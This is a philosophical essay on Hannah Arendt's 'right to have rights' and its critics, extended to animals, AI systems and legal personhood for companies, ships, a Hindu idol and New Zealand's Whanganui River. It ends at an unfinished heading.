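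If Arendt were claiming only that nobody enforced the rights of stateless people, it would be enough to reply that a right still exists when it is violated.

She has a further argument, which is clearest in an essay that she later reworked for the chapter. Arendt (1949), in *Es gibt nur ein einziges Menschenrecht* ("There is only one human right"), holds that rights exist only because we share the earth with other people. Rights derived from human nature or from God's command would have to remain valid even if only one human being existed. (This is the German version. DeGooyer and Hunt trace the phrase "a right to have rights" to the English one, published in the magazine *Modern Review* in summer 1949, though Critical Legal Thinking's *Hannah Arendt* (2019) dates the essay's first appearance to 1946.)

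A defender of inherent rights can answer that the last human being alive would still have conditional standing. Anyone who turned up would owe her decent treatment because of what she is. This answer seems right for duties everyone owes to everyone, such as the duty not to kill. It helps less with what the stateless lacked, which was a particular country that would admit them, give them papers and listen to them. As with the nurse's vote, human nature does not settle which country that should be.

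The essay reaches a conclusion more definite than any in the book. Arendt argues that people have only one right simply as human beings, which is never to be deprived of citizenship or excluded from the rights their community guarantees. Putting someone in a concentration camp violates this right, but imprisonment does not. All other rights belong to citizens and vary with history, and Arendt thinks it absurd to say that everyone is born with a right to unemployment benefit. Only a community of nations can guarantee the one human right. Violating it is the crime against humanity, which she thinks could justify disregarding a state's sovereignty, but she leaves aggressive war and ordinary oppression to treaties and alliances.

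A right against expulsion would not help someone born stateless, who has no citizenship to lose. But Arendt also describes the right as every human being's right to membership in a political community, which sounds like a claim to be admitted to one. She does not say which community would have a duty to admit them. In the book she writes that humanity itself should guarantee the right, but adds that it is far from certain whether this is possible.

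### What she takes from Burke

In his 1790 attack on the French Revolution, the British politician and writer Edmund Burke called the rights of man an abstraction. He preferred the "rights of an Englishman", which people inherit and pass on to their children. Arendt thought events had proved him right in practice, because people who lost their national rights had always lost their human rights too, and had so far recovered them only by gaining national rights, as Jews had in Israel.

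She calls this confirmation of Burke "ironical, bitter, and belated", but does not adopt his theory. Inherited national rights are no use to people whose nation has thrown them out. She also blames nationalism for much of the problem, because it had turned the state from an instrument of the law into an instrument of the nation. Israel illustrates the difficulty. Arendt notes that its founding added 700,000 to 800,000 Arabs to the world's stateless. In the 1949 essay she insists that, besides national rights, there must be one right that does not come from a nation. The political theorist Judith Shklar accordingly reads her as asking for citizenship as a legal and political entitlement, not for an organic community or nationality.

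### Equality as something people make

People receive both Burke's inherited rights and the natural rights he attacked at birth. Arendt denies that we receive equality this way. Contrary to the first article of the Universal Declaration, she writes that "we are not born equal", and that we become equal as members of a group when we decide to guarantee each other equal rights.

Arendt thinks that most of what people have at birth, such as their bodies and talents, makes them different from each other. Friends and family can love someone for these things without needing a reason. In public life, in her view, such differences tend to arouse hatred and mistrust when others see nothing else. If a white community treats a black man only as black, it explains everything he does by his race, and he can no longer do anything that others will regard as his own act. Citizenship allows people to deal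 with one another as equals even if they are not alike.

In *Arendt and the Modern State*, Tsao argues that Arendt and Hegel both hold that people become full human agents only by recognising each other's rights through the institutions of a state. If they are right, the properties view has the order partly backwards, because some of the abilities that seem to earn a person her standing depend on her already having it. This is plausible for the ability to act in public, which requires other people to take notice, but much less so for consciousness or the capacity to suffer, which stateless people plainly kept.

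A mutual guarantee also covers only the people who take part in it. Arendt says that political organisation produces equality insofar as the principle of justice guides it, and this seems to introduce a standard that the members did not invent. She says little about where that standard comes from, and later theorists of equality as a political commitment have had to work that out.

### Dignity and the limits of majorities

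Arendt thinks people produce equality by organising, but she does not think right is simply whatever a community decides. She says that a human being can lose all the so-called Rights of Man without losing human dignity. It is unclear how much she means by this, because she says in the next sentence that losing a political community does expel a person from humanity. But she plainly regards the expulsion as a wrong done to that person, who must therefore still have enough moral standing to be wronged.

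Arendt also warns against any theory that identifies right with what is good for some group, as in Hitler's motto that right is what is good for the German people. She thinks the problem remains even if the group is the whole human race, because a highly organised humanity might one day conclude by majority vote that it would be better off liquidating some of its members. World government would not remove this danger, since it could carry out the decision.

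In this example every relevant institution has approved the killing, and Arendt still thinks it would be wrong. She therefore relies on a standard above the community's decision, but she does not identify it. She says religion and natural law once supplied such a standard but have lost their authority, and commentators still disagree about what could ground the right to have rights instead. The warning does not appear in the 1949 German essay, which puts more trust in a community of nations. Elsewhere in *Origins*, in a passage Tsao cites, she calls protecting "man's rights as man" the modern state's supreme task. She disputes the human rights tradition's account of where rights come from and who guarantees them, but she does not reject its aim of protecting everyone.

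### The mask and the voice

In *Origins*, Arendt lists legal personality among the things a stateless person has lost. In *On Revolution* (1963), she explains legal personality through the Latin word *persona*, which originally meant an actor's mask that covered his face but let his voice sound through. Roman law used the same word for a citizen's legal personality, which gave him a part to play in public and allowed him to speak in it. Someone without a *persona* was merely *homo*, a human being outside the law, such as a slave. *The Person from Arendt's Perspective*, a 2012 post by the Hannah Arendt Center, describes the person as an interface between oneself and others, not as something hidden behind the mask.

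On Arendt's account, human beings who appear before the law are artificial persons, just as monasteries and companies are, because the court deals with a bearer of rights and duties that the law has created. This legal mask protects a defendant because he can expect to be judged on what he did, whatever the judge thinks of his face or his ancestors. The stateless man in the burglary test gets such a mask when the police charge him with theft.

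But the law does not supply the voice behind the mask, so even on this picture standing seems to require something of its holder. This might be a functional capacity, such as the ability to speak and act, and need not be an intrinsic moral property.

Arendt thinks the French revolutionaries misunderstood this. They wanted to free the natural human being behind the mask, but the Terror, their campaign of mass executions, left everyone without the mask's protection. They also came to see the poor as sufferers to rescue and no longer as future citizens. She contrasts them with the American colonists, who went to their town assemblies because they enjoyed debating and making decisions, and she quotes John Adams on everyone's desire to be "seen, heard, talked of". However, her picture of politics leaves out a good deal. She thinks attempts to end poverty by political means are futile and dangerous,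 but a citizen too poor to attend the assembly may have a legal mask and still go unheard.

### The phrase in American law, and the stateless today

The phrase "the right to have rights" entered American law in 1958, in two Supreme Court cases decided on the same day. In *Perez v. Brownell*, the Court upheld a law that took citizenship from Americans who voted in foreign elections. Chief Justice Earl Warren dissented, calling citizenship "nothing less than the right to have rights". In *Trop v. Dulles*, a soldier had lost his citizenship because a court-martial convicted him of wartime desertion, although he had been away for less than a day. Warren was on the winning side in that case, and wrote that the punishment was cruel and unusual and that a person who suffers it has lost the right to have rights. The Court overruled *Perez* in 1967.

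Warren did not credit Arendt in either opinion, but DeGooyer and Hunt trace the phrase to her through a lower court's opinion that the justices consulted when they discussed *Perez*. That opinion cited a 1955 *Yale Law Journal* article that quoted the phrase from *Origins*. Until about 2000, most people who used the phrase attributed it to Warren.

Warren's version of the right to have rights is narrower than Arendt's. He was protecting Americans from losing a citizenship they already had, and his argument does not apply to people who never had one. Arendt also worried about the loss of citizenship, and she notes in her revised edition that the United States was seriously considering taking it from native-born Communists. But she meant the right for people whom no state would accept.

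Stateless people can now appeal to treaties and international courts that did not exist when Arendt wrote her essay. DeGooyer and Hunt report that the political theorist Seyla Benhabib thinks Arendt was too quick to conclude that only a nation-state can reliably guarantee rights. Even so, the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, estimated that 4.5 million people were stateless at the end of 2025. According to Polskie Radio (2026), the agency cautioned that the true number is probably much higher, because many stateless groups go unregistered. The largest group is the Rohingya of Myanmar. UNHCR's *Global Trends Report 2025* (2026) puts their number at 1.8 million, of whom about 1.2 million live in Bangladesh as refugees. During 2025, 46,100 stateless people acquired a nationality, about 1% of the reported total.

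## What kind of right the right to have rights is, and who could hold it

Arendt's phrase "the right to have rights" uses the word "right" twice, and it is hard to see how both uses could mean the same thing. If rights exist only where the members of a community guarantee them to one another, a stateless woman has none, because she belongs to no community. If she still has a right to join one, then at least one right exists that no community guarantees, and the theory is false. If she has no such right, then the countries that turn her away deny her nothing she is entitled to, and Arendt has no grounds for complaint on her behalf.

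Appealing to a larger community does not settle what kind of right the right to have rights is. Arendt wanted humanity as a whole to guarantee it, but if humanity's institutions excluded someone, we would have to ask what kind of right that person had to belong to them. The same question arises at every level, creating a regress.

For DeGooyer and Hunt, the puzzle is how someone who belongs to no political community can assert a right to enter one if only members can assert rights. A lawyer or a friendly government can speak for that person, but it is harder to explain what right they would be asserting.

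### A moral right behind the legal ones

Michelman (1996), in *Parsing "A Right To Have Rights"*, argues that Arendt cannot accept the obvious solution, which is to treat the right to have rights as moral and the others as legal. On his reading, she thinks rights come from people's participation in producing them, so she has no separate realm of abstract moral rights that could compel a state to admit anyone. But refugees have not taken part in producing the rights of the country they have reached, so they have no basis for claiming a right to have rights. Michelman thinks Arendt could escape this paradox only by putting that right on a different moral plane from the others, which she declined to do.

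This reading does not reintroduce an intrinsic property, because it makes rights depend on what people have done together. Its serious drawback is that the people Arendt had in mind cannot use the right. This paradox is slightly overstated as history, since many refugees had worked and paid taxes for decades in the countries that expelled them, and so had helped to produce rights there. But this would give a German Jew a claim against Germany, which was no use to him at the French border, and a child born stateless had not contributed anywhere.

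Seyla Benhabib adopts the solution that Michelman rules out. In her interpretation, which DeGooyer and Hunt call the most influential one, the "right" is a moral entitlement of every individual, and the "rights" are legal entitlements of citizens. The regress stops because the moral right does not depend on membership. Arendt does not say what the moral right rests on, so Benhabib takes a ground from Kant, that each human being is a free, rational agent and therefore an end in itself. Everyone has the right simply by belonging to the human species. This is a version of the properties view, and Benhabib acknowledges that it goes beyond Arendt's text.

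A later version relies less on species. Benhabib (2011), in *Is There a Human Right to Democracy?*, argues that if I want to justify to you how we should both act, I must respect your ability to accept or reject my reasons. She calls this ability communicative freedom and assumes that every human being who speaks a natural language has it. Human rights are moral principles that protect its exercise once the law adopts them. The right to have rights becomes each person's claim that the world community should recognise and protect her as a legal person, whichever state she belongs to.

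Benhabib thinks this improves on theories that ground rights in agency alone, because my need for freedom in order to act does not oblige you to leave me free unless we also recognise each other as equals. But her own argument seems to have a similar gap. A government that puts people on a train to the border is usually not trying to justify anything to them. Benhabib explains why it could not justify the expulsion to them if it tried, but the government might ask why it owes them a justification at all.

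Communicative freedom is also something individuals have, so Benhabib's theory again relies on a property, though a more social one than rationality alone. Benhabib says she is describing conditions of human experience, not human nature. But newborn infants do not speak and some disabled people never will, so her theory needs the same kinds of repair as theories based on rationality.

In the master's thesis *Hannah Arendt and Human Rights*, Cartland (1992) suggests that Arendt might have raised another objection, a political one, against defenders of universal moral rights. The argument would be that such rights are conventional for the society that creates them, but no different from natural rights for a society that has them pressed on it from outside. That society could reasonably regard them as irrelevant.

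Benhabib answers that communities remake outside norms as they argue about them. *Human Rights and the Critique of "Humanitarian Reason"* (Benhabib 2014) gives the example of Tunisia, which was drafting a constitution while bound by the UN convention on discrimination against women. Religious women's groups rejected the convention's idea of equality and proposed "complementary" roles for men and women, but they were still debating the convention's own terms. Parliament eventually passed an article guaranteeing women's rights and parity in elected bodies, which Benhabib thinks may have resulted partly from the debate. This answers Cartland's objection reasonably well for Tunisians, who were already citizens and could join in, but stateless people usually have no such debate to join.

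### Being born as a ground

Arendt refused to base rights on human nature because, as Benhabib explains, she thought that concept treats people as natural objects with a fixed essence. She wrote instead about the human condition, the circumstances in which people live. One of these is natality, the fact that people enter the world as newcomers and can begin something nobody could have predicted.

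The philosopher Peg Birmingham (2006) grounds the right to have rights in natality. In a passage that Benhabib quotes, Birmingham writes that the event of natality itself gives each actor a right to a "temporary sojourn on the face of the earth". Natality has an advantage over rationality as a ground, because being born is not an accomplishment and does not come in degrees. Birth also happens among other people, which fits Arendt's belief that rights exist only because we share the earth.

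Whether natality reintroduces an intrinsic property depends on what the term means. If it is the event of being born, it covers infants and people with severe disabilities, but it also covers calves and puppies, and we would still need to know why being born gives anyone a claim. If it is the capacity to begin something new, it is a functional capacity, which people presumably have in different degrees. Defenders could say that birth matters because it brings a new beginner into the world, but then the claim rests on the capacity. Benhabib thinks Birmingham addresses the problem of the missing foundation in Arendt's thought without resolving it. A right to be somewhere on earth is also weaker than the right Arendt described, since a refugee in an internment camp is already somewhere.

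### Claiming rights that nobody has granted

The French philosopher Jacques Rancière thinks it is a mistake to look for a kind of being that possesses the right in advance. In his 2004 essay *Who Is the Subject of the Rights of Man?*, he argues that on Arendt's account, human rights belong either to people who have no other rights, in which case they are worth nothing, or to citizens, in which case they add nothing to the rights citizens already have.

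Rancière illustrates his solution with Olympe de Gouges, a writer of the French Revolution. The revolutionaries had declared everyone equal but gave women no part in politics. De Gouges argued that if a woman could go to the scaffold, she was also entitled to go to the assembly. Her argument resembles Arendt's point about the burglar, because in both cases the law, when it punishes, treats as an equal someone it otherwise ignores. Women lacked rights that the declaration seemed to promise them, and by arguing in public they exercised political abilities that the law denied them. On this view, people gain rights by acting as if they already had them, and no earlier right has to authorise them to do so.

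Rancière requires claimants to be able to argue, but not to have any moral property. He says elsewhere that even someone who obeys an order must understand it, and is to that extent the equal of the person who gives it. The ability to argue is a functional capacity, and requiring it excludes people who cannot make a claim for themselves. Rancière is suspicious of those who claim rights for others. In a passage Benhabib quotes, he complains that human rights had become the rights of victims who could not enact them, and that upholding them had turned into a "right to invasion". Benhabib considers this disillusionment understandable but wrong, since international law also gives people a vocabulary for their own claims. She mentions the *sans-papiers*, undocumented migrants in France who have campaigned for legal status.

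Tsao finds a related idea in Arendt. He reads the right to have rights as the right to claim rights and, if necessary, fight for them. This explains why Arendt distinguished people oppressed by a tyrant, who could still fight for their freedom, from the stateless. But on Tsao's reading, a person needs political recognition before she can join the struggle, whereas Rancière thinks the struggle can come first. Undocumented migrants who organise are evidence for Rancière's view, although the police can still deport them.

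People can act as if they had a right without having one. Settlers who seize a village may sincerely claim the land and succeed in keeping it. Näsström (2014), in *The Right to Have Rights*, says that if the right to have rights comes into being only when people claim or take it, something more is needed to distinguish right from might. She tries to supply this by connecting the right to democracy as a form of government, drawing on Montesquieu's idea that each form of government has a principle that guides action. This gives grounds for criticising the settlers, but it makes the right depend on the case for democracy.

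The political theorist Ayten Gündoğdu also emphasises practice. In *Animal Trouble*, Gündoğdu (2024) summarises a position from her earlier book on statelessness, that Arendt turns away from metaphysical foundations and towards the political practices through which people found human rights. A country's first constitution gets its force from the people who declare it and continue to uphold it, since no earlier constitution authorises it. If the right to have rights works the same way, the regress never starts. But a right that people have to found may not exist where nobody has founded it, and it is then unclear what wrong the stateless suffer. Gündoğdu's account of what entitles the rightless to be persons, which she developed for animals, brings in facts about what the rightless are like.

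### People whom Arendt's account leaves out

Arendt ties the right to have rights to speech, action and a share in building a common world. This account could exclude people whose actions and institutions a community's existing members fail to recognise, and critics believe Arendt's own work excludes people in this way.

In *Origins* Arendt describes the encounter between African peoples and the Boers, descendants of Dutch settlers in southern Africa. She writes that what frightened the Europeans was that the Africans "behaved like a part of nature", and so seemed to lack a specifically human world. Tsao reports that many critics, including George Kateb in his book on her, have objected that she seems to tell the story entirely from the Europeans' side.

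Tsao calls Arendt's wording disconcerting and far too clumsy, but he defends her purpose, which he thinks was to diagnose racism. She says at the outset that Europeans who adopted the idea of race committed "the most terrible massacres in recent history", and cites the Congo, where by her figures the population fell from 20 to 40 million to 8 million. In her account, the Boers are the ones who degenerate. They treat Africans as raw material, stop doing their own farming, and become unable to live under law even with one another. By denying their common humanity with the people they enslave, they ruin their own ability to act responsibly.

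This is a good defence against the charge that Arendt excused the killing, but a weaker one against the charge that her theory excludes people. She later says that statelessness throws people back into a state of nature like that of "savages", who live and die without contributing anything to a common world. If a life is fully human only when it contributes to such a world, then the Africans she describes were not living fully human lives even before Europeans arrived. A defender can reply that her description was wrong, since African societies had laws and politics of their own, and that the theory does not depend on it. But nothing in the theory helped her see the mistake, and a government that wanted to exclude people could deliberately misdescribe them in the same way.

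Tsao's defence attributes to Arendt the thesis that people's claims are valid because they express capacities common to all human beings, not because of descent or skin colour. This is an excellent reason to reject racism, but it relies on shared human capacities, which Arendt seemed to have given up as a ground for rights.

Arendt's 1959 essay *Reflections on Little Rock* drew similar criticism. She opposed laws that required segregation, but she also opposed using federal power to integrate schools, partly because she saw schooling as part of social life, where she thought people should be free to discriminate. Her distinction between politics and society would have left Black children shut out of white schools even though they were already citizens. The novelist Ralph Ellison objected that she had not understood what Black parents were asking of their children, and she later conceded the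 point in a letter to him.

### Animals that appear to one another

In *The Human Condition* (1958), Arendt writes that only human beings can communicate themselves, and not merely something such as hunger or fear. She grants animals much more in her unfinished last book, *The Life of the Mind*, where she draws on the Swiss zoologist Adolf Portmann. Portmann thought biologists paid too much attention to survival. He pointed out that the visible parts of a hummingbird's feathers shimmer with colour while the covered parts do not, and concluded that feathers are partly there to be seen. Arendt infers that every living thing has an urge to display itself and needs others to perceive it. She had treated plurality as a feature of human life, but now calls it "the law of the earth".

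But Arendt still ranks humans above other animals. She says an animal can only display the properties it has, whereas a human can choose which image to present and can therefore be a hypocrite. Gündoğdu uses Arendt's own arguments against this distinction. Arendt compares an animal's camouflage to hypocrisy, and Portmann describes crabs that disguise themselves by attaching pieces of sponge to their bodies. More importantly, Arendt had argued for years that people do not control what their actions mean, because others interpret and respond to them. She also denied that a hidden inner self stands behind what others see. Ranking humans higher because they consciously manage how they appear reintroduces that inner self.

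The point about control is stronger than the one about crabs. Portmann calls the crab's disguise deliberate only in the sense that it is aimed at an observer's eye, and a crab could disguise itself in this way without choosing to. Gündoğdu's considered view is that conscious choice is not what matters.

She then applies this to the right to have rights. Like stateless people, animals depend on the goodwill of others, and laws against cruelty do not stop captivity or exploitation that involves no pain. The usual remedy is to argue that some animals are persons because they are conscious or sentient. Gündoğdu objects that this makes similarity to humans the test, and so favours chimpanzees and gorillas. She prefers Arendt's idea of the legal person as a mask. If law makes persons and political judgment decides whom to recognise, we can recognise animals too. Animals cannot speak in court, but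 representatives can speak for them, as they do for humans who cannot speak for themselves. Diego Rossello, in an article that Gündoğdu discusses, goes further and treats animals as political actors whose appearance itself makes a claim on us.

This is a convincing argument that we *may* make animals persons. It is harder to conclude from it that we must, because a community that decides against animals has also made a political judgment. Gündoğdu says such a judgment would rest on a speciesist ideology, but to call it a mistake she needs a reason that does not depend on the community's decision. She finds one in "worldliness", the fact that we share a world with other species in which we appear and respond to one another.

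Worldliness is partly relational, but it also requires each participant to have a certain capacity. In Arendt's late work, the beings that belong to the world in this sense are those to whom things appear, and she calls them sentient. A stone doesn't qualify because, although others can see it, nothing appears to it. So although Gündoğdu rejects sentience as the foundation of animal rights, a being still needs a capacity very close to sentience to count as worldly.

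Arendt originally defined the right as being judged by one's actions and opinions, which also fits animals poorly. A dog that bites a stranger does not gain a trial or a lawyer, since any hearing is likely to be its owner's. By the burglary test the dog is outside the law, but being held responsible for the bite probably would not benefit it. A place in the community for dogs would have to consist of other things, such as protection, somewhere to live and a representative when officials make decisions that affect them.

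### Producing speech and answering for it

An AI system that converses fluently is in some ways the opposite case. It can accept or reject a proposal, give reasons, and act on its answer if people connect it to the right tools. It speaks, if speech means producing words that others can understand and answer. But Arendt is concerned with speech by which others can judge the speaker. Benhabib likewise says that a person gives reasons as the author of her actions, and that others recognise her as responsible for them.

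Suppose a company uses an AI system to negotiate with its customers, and the system promises a Friday delivery that never arrives. The customer complains to the company, which is responsible for the promise and pays. Engineers may modify the system, but nobody asks it to make amends or gives it a trial in which to explain itself. Its legal position would not have improved if it had stolen the goods.

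This leaves open whether an AI system could hold the right to have rights. Nothing that stateless people did affected how others treated them, so they too would have failed a test that required them to be answerable already. The condition must therefore be that a being *could* answer for itself if others admitted it to a community. Most of the refugees had already shown this ability as citizens, but no AI system has a comparable record.

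Answerability has some functional requirements. A system would have to keep track of what it had said and done, give reasons that actually governed its conduct, and change that conduct when criticism was justified. Engineers could test for these abilities without deciding whether the system was conscious. It is less clear whether the system would also need something to lose. A company can pay a fine without feeling anything, but its owners bear the cost. If answering for an act requires that a penalty be bad for the one who acted, then a system's answerability depends on whether it has interests, which again raises the question of its moral status.

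A further difficulty is whether copies of a model would count as distinct speakers. In *The Human Condition*, Arendt distinguishes the uniqueness that people reveal through speech from the mere "otherness" of multiplied objects, which are separate but not distinct individuals. A thousand copies of a model giving the same answer look like multiplied objects. Copies that lived through different events and came to hold different opinions would be closer to what she meant by plurality, but she gives no rule for deciding what counts as a distinct speaker.

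Arendt's earlier and later accounts also favour different candidates. Her earlier emphasis on speech seems to favour a talking machine over a dog. *The Life of the Mind*, which concerns living things that both perceive and appear, favours the dog, since a machine is not alive and may perceive nothing. She never says which account determines who can hold the right, and she had introduced the phrase years before either account. She therefore leaves open whether speech counts only if the world appears to the speaker, and whether membership could make a machine answerable or would only let people treat it as if it were.

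Gündoğdu does not discuss AI, but her account of legal personality as a mask could extend to it. She compares personhood to the figure of speech that gives a voice to absent, dead or inanimate things. On this account, a representative could speak for an AI system, as one could for an animal. But if the representative worked for the company that built the system, a court would have trouble telling whether the representative was speaking for the system or for the company.

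## Legal persons as creations of law

Arendt's picture of the legal person as a mask resembles a view many lawyers hold for reasons unrelated to refugees. They think a legal person is anything to which the law gives rights and duties, and that nothing else has to be true of it first. John Salmond, who wrote a classic treatise on jurisprudence, thought the law could give legal personality even to a purely imaginary being.

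### Kelsen's person without a subject

The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen wanted a theory of law that borrowed nothing from morality, politics or psychology. In *Pure Theory of Law* (1934, revised in 1960), he argued that "person" is a legal concept, distinct from the biological concept "human being". On his account, when lawyers say that a woman owns a house and owes tax on it, they describe a set of legal norms. Some of these norms allow or require her to do things, and others require people to leave her alone. "Person" names the point to which lawyers attribute all these norms so that they can talk about them together. Kelsen denied that a legal subject exists before the norms and then acquires them.

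On this account, the woman's legal personality is as much a construction as a company's, even though she is a human being. The norms grouped under her name concern what one human being may or must do, while those grouped under a company's name concern what many may or must do. Suppose a court orders a company to pay a supplier. The law requires the payment, and the company's own rules determine who has to make it. When the finance director makes the transfer, lawyers attribute that act to the company.

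Kelsen accepted that if a creditor's right is only the other side of the debtor's duty to pay, then an animal, a plant or a lifeless object has a right in the same sense whenever someone has a duty to treat it in a certain way. He also suspected that the idea that rights holders exist before the law had a political use, which was to protect private property from legislatures. A defender of inherent dignity could answer that the idea also protects people's lives from legislatures.

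### Dewey on dry wine and trees

Dewey (1926), an American philosopher and self-described layman in law, wrote in *The Historic Background of Corporate Legal Personality*, "Put roughly, 'person' signifies what law makes it signify." He compared the word to "dry" when applied to wine. Nobody argues that a dry wine must have the properties of dry solids, or that it cannot be dry because it is wet. Similarly, the old common law called an illegitimate child *filius nullius*, nobody's son. Judges who used the phrase knew that the child had a biological father, and meant that he lacked the specific rights of a son born in wedlock.

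Dewey attacked the assumption that an entity must have certain properties before the law can make it a person. Ideas about these properties had changed repeatedly with theology and philosophy, and old ideas had survived alongside new ones, so courts that relied on these ideas produced confusion. Meanwhile, courts and legislatures did their work without agreeing on the nature of a legal subject, and sometimes without any theory of it.

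Dewey considers the objection that if no properties matter, then molecules, trees and tables should be as eligible to be legal subjects as people and companies. He answers with the philosopher Charles Peirce's principle that we should define a thing by its effects, not by an inner essence. Some things act differently, or have different social consequences, depending on which rights and duties they have. A company that can be liable for its debts behaves differently from one that cannot, but a tree would behave the same whatever rights it had, and Dewey concludes that this is why trees are not legal subjects.

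This test seems either to exclude infants, whom the law treats as persons, or to admit trees. A newborn who owns a house behaves just like one who doesn't, so she fails the test if only her own behavior counts. If we also count what other people do because of her rights, she passes, but so does a tree with a right not to be cut down, because loggers will treat it differently. Dewey might not have minded much, since he thought it a verbal matter which bearers of rights and duties we call "persons".

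### Pretended persons and real groups

Dewey was writing about a long dispute over companies and other corporate bodies. Under the fiction theory, associated with the German jurist Friedrich Carl von Savigny, only human beings are persons by nature, and the law pretends that a corporation is one. The concession theory holds that a corporation has personality because the state grants it. Chesterman thinks the two theories have different origins but amount to the same thing, and that they fit the practice of legislatures and judges better than rival theories do. He quotes the US Supreme Court, which in 1819 called a corporation "an artificial being, invisible, intangible, and existing only in contemplation of law".

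Real-entity theorists deny that the state makes corporate persons. Otto von Gierke, another German jurist, held that an organised group is a living organism with its own will, and that the law only recognises it. The historian Frederic Maitland introduced this view to English readers. According to *The Corporation Is a Person*, the debate flourished in nineteenth-century France and Germany, while British and American jurists showed little interest in it. American judges still had to decide whether the words "person" and "citizen" in the Constitution covered corporations.

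Dewey notes that the dispute drew much of its force from controversies over the legal status of religious congregations and later of trade unions. If the state grants a union its personality, then the state can apparently take it back. But if the union is already a real person, a government that dissolves it destroys something the government didn't create.

Both sides still assumed that a true person needs some inner quality, usually a will, and they disagreed about whether groups have it. Dewey wanted to remove that assumption. Gierke's theory comes close to basing a group's legal standing on its intrinsic properties, though a group's will need not give it moral status. Kelsen's position differs slightly from the fiction theory, because he doesn't treat a company's legal personality as a pretence. If legal personality is a construction in every case, a company has it as truly as a human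 being does. Dewey cites a remark by the American lawyer Arthur Machen that an artificial lake is not an imaginary lake.

### The company

A company acts through its directors, officers and employees. It can hold property and debts, and its rights are its own. *Corporate Person-hood and Constitutional Rights for Corporations* makes this point against the idea that a company merely passes on its members' rights, and adds that a company should have only the rights appropriate to a corporate person. Dewey gives the example of married women, who could not make contracts under the old common law. If several of them had been able to form a corporation, it could have made contracts that its members could not.

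Officials justify the status mainly by arguing that people invest more readily if they can lose only what they put in. Lawmakers used to grant personality by a special charter or statute, which made the purpose easy to see. During the twentieth century the grant became a formality, so nobody now has to state a reason for creating a particular company. The purpose still limits the protection owners receive. Limited liability moves some risk from investors to creditors, and if owners abuse it, courts can sometimes "pierce the corporate veil" and hold them personally liable. Advocates of legal personality for AI systems usually take the company as their model.

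### The ship

When a shipowner doesn't pay a fuel bill, the owner may be on another continent. The supplier can instead bring an action *in rem*, meaning an action against a thing, and ask a court to arrest the ship while it is in port. The owner usually then appears, provides security for the debt and gets the ship back. If nobody appears, the court can sell the ship and pay the claimants from the proceeds.

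American admiralty judges have often described the ship itself as the defendant. Its legal personality consists almost entirely of liabilities. Its value can be used to pay a debt, but it doesn't own a bank account or a cargo, and its owner has to defend it. In 1844 the Supreme Court upheld the forfeiture of the *Malek Adhel*, whose captain had attacked other vessels without the owners' knowledge. Justice Joseph Story treated the ship as the offender on the practical ground that seizing it was the only adequate way to suppress such wrongs or compensate the victims. The owners' innocence made no difference, and nobody suggested that the ship was guilty in the way its captain was.

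Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, wrote that the law treated ships "as if endowed with personality". According to Kelsen, the words "as if" can mislead. Under a provision of the German Commercial Code that he discussed, someone who does not return goods in time counts as having accepted them. Kelsen thought the legislature wanted to give both cases the same consequences without writing the rules out twice, not to pretend that the person had accepted the goods. Ships can likewise be arrested without being treated as persons. In *The Indian Grace (No 2)*, decided in 1997, the House of Lords held that the owners are the real defendants in an action *in rem*, and English creditors can still have ships arrested.

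### The idol

Mutty Lal Mullick, a wealthy Hindu in Calcutta, consecrated an idol in his house and died in 1846. His adopted son Jadulal later built a hall for its worship, and in 1888 he signed a deed dedicating the building to the idol. The deed forbade anyone to remove the idol until the family provided another building of at least equal value. After Jadulal died, his three sons took turns conducting the worship for a year each. The second son, Pramatha, twice moved the idol to his own house for his year. When he tried to do this again in 1917, his brother Pradyumna objected because of the deed.

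The dispute reached the Privy Council in London, then the final court of appeal for British India. Giving its judgment in *Pramatha Nath Mullick vs Pradyumna Kumar Mullick*, Shaw (1925) called a Hindu idol a "juristic entity" that can sue and be sued. The *shebait*, who looks after the idol's worship and manages its property, acts for it, with powers like those of someone managing an estate for an infant heir. In the Calcutta court, a lawyer had argued that the family simply owned the idol and, when the judges pressed him, had said that Jadulal could have thrown it into the river. Shaw rejected the idea that a family idol is merely movable property. Jadulal had given the building to the idol, which the law regarded as able to receive it, and he had not given the idol to anyone.

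Shaw concluded that "the will of the idol in regard to location must be respected". The *shebait* expresses that will, and the court will follow him as long as he acts consistently with the reverent and proper conduct of the family's worship. But here the *shebaits* disagreed and nobody had represented the idol separately, so Shaw sent the case back to Calcutta for the court to appoint a disinterested "next friend", a person who conducts a case for someone unable to do so. He also wanted the women of the family to take part, because they had a right to join in the worship but not to manage it.

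Shaw based his decision on the religious custom of the Hindus and the courts' long recognition of it. He quoted another judge's description of worshippers treating the image as a living being, offering it food, changing its clothes and putting it to rest at night, but did not ask whether the image enjoyed this treatment. He wrote that the idol symbolises the divinity and has a separate status "in the eye of the law". A judge who thought the idol was an ordinary piece of metal could have decided the case the same way.

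### The river

New Zealand's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* gave the Whanganui River a more elaborate legal position. Section 14 makes Te Awa Tupua, the whole river from the mountains to the sea, a legal person with all the rights, powers, duties and liabilities of one. Collins and Esterling (2019), in *Fluid Personality*, describe this as the first legislation anywhere to declare a river a legal person, and note that it enables the river to sue those who harm it. Two people act for the river in an office called Te Pou Tupua. The Māori tribes (iwi) with interests in the river nominate one, and the government nominates the other. They must act in the river's interests, and they are not personally liable for what they do in good faith.

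The river has fewer rights than the phrase "all the rights" suggests. It received the parts of its bed that the Crown had owned, which it cannot sell or mortgage, but not private land, roads or structures such as bridges. It also has a fund for its health and well-being. It did not gain ownership of its water or fish, and existing permits and the rights of state-owned companies remain valid. Damming the river or taking water from it does not require Te Pou Tupua's consent, although building on the riverbed may. For tax purposes, the river and its two representatives count as one person.

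In the Act's long statement of its grounds, the Crown admits that it breached the Treaty of Waitangi, its 1840 agreement with Māori chiefs. It removed eel weirs to let steamboats through, took gravel without compensation, and failed to consult Whanganui Iwi about a power scheme that diverted the river's headwaters. The tribe also litigated over the riverbed from 1938 to 1962, because English law required a claim to a piece of land and had no way to express a claim about the river as a whole. Treating the river as a person helps to correct this. Adrian Rurawhe, the local Māori MP, told New Zealand's public broadcaster RNZ (2017) that his people connect the river's well-being directly with their own.

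Supporters of the creation view can point to the Act's definitions, which describe Te Awa Tupua as "the legal person created by section 14". But section 12 describes the river as an "indivisible and living whole" with physical and metaphysical elements. The Crown accepts this description in its apology and acknowledges that the recognition is based on the customs and knowledge of Whanganui Iwi. *Ruruku Whakatupua Te Mana o Te Awa Tupua*, the part of the settlement deed that sets out the river's status, refers to a "natural law" binding the people and the river to each other. Someone who accepts the tribe's account can therefore say that Parliament created a new legal status for something that already existed and already mattered.

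### Kurki's objection

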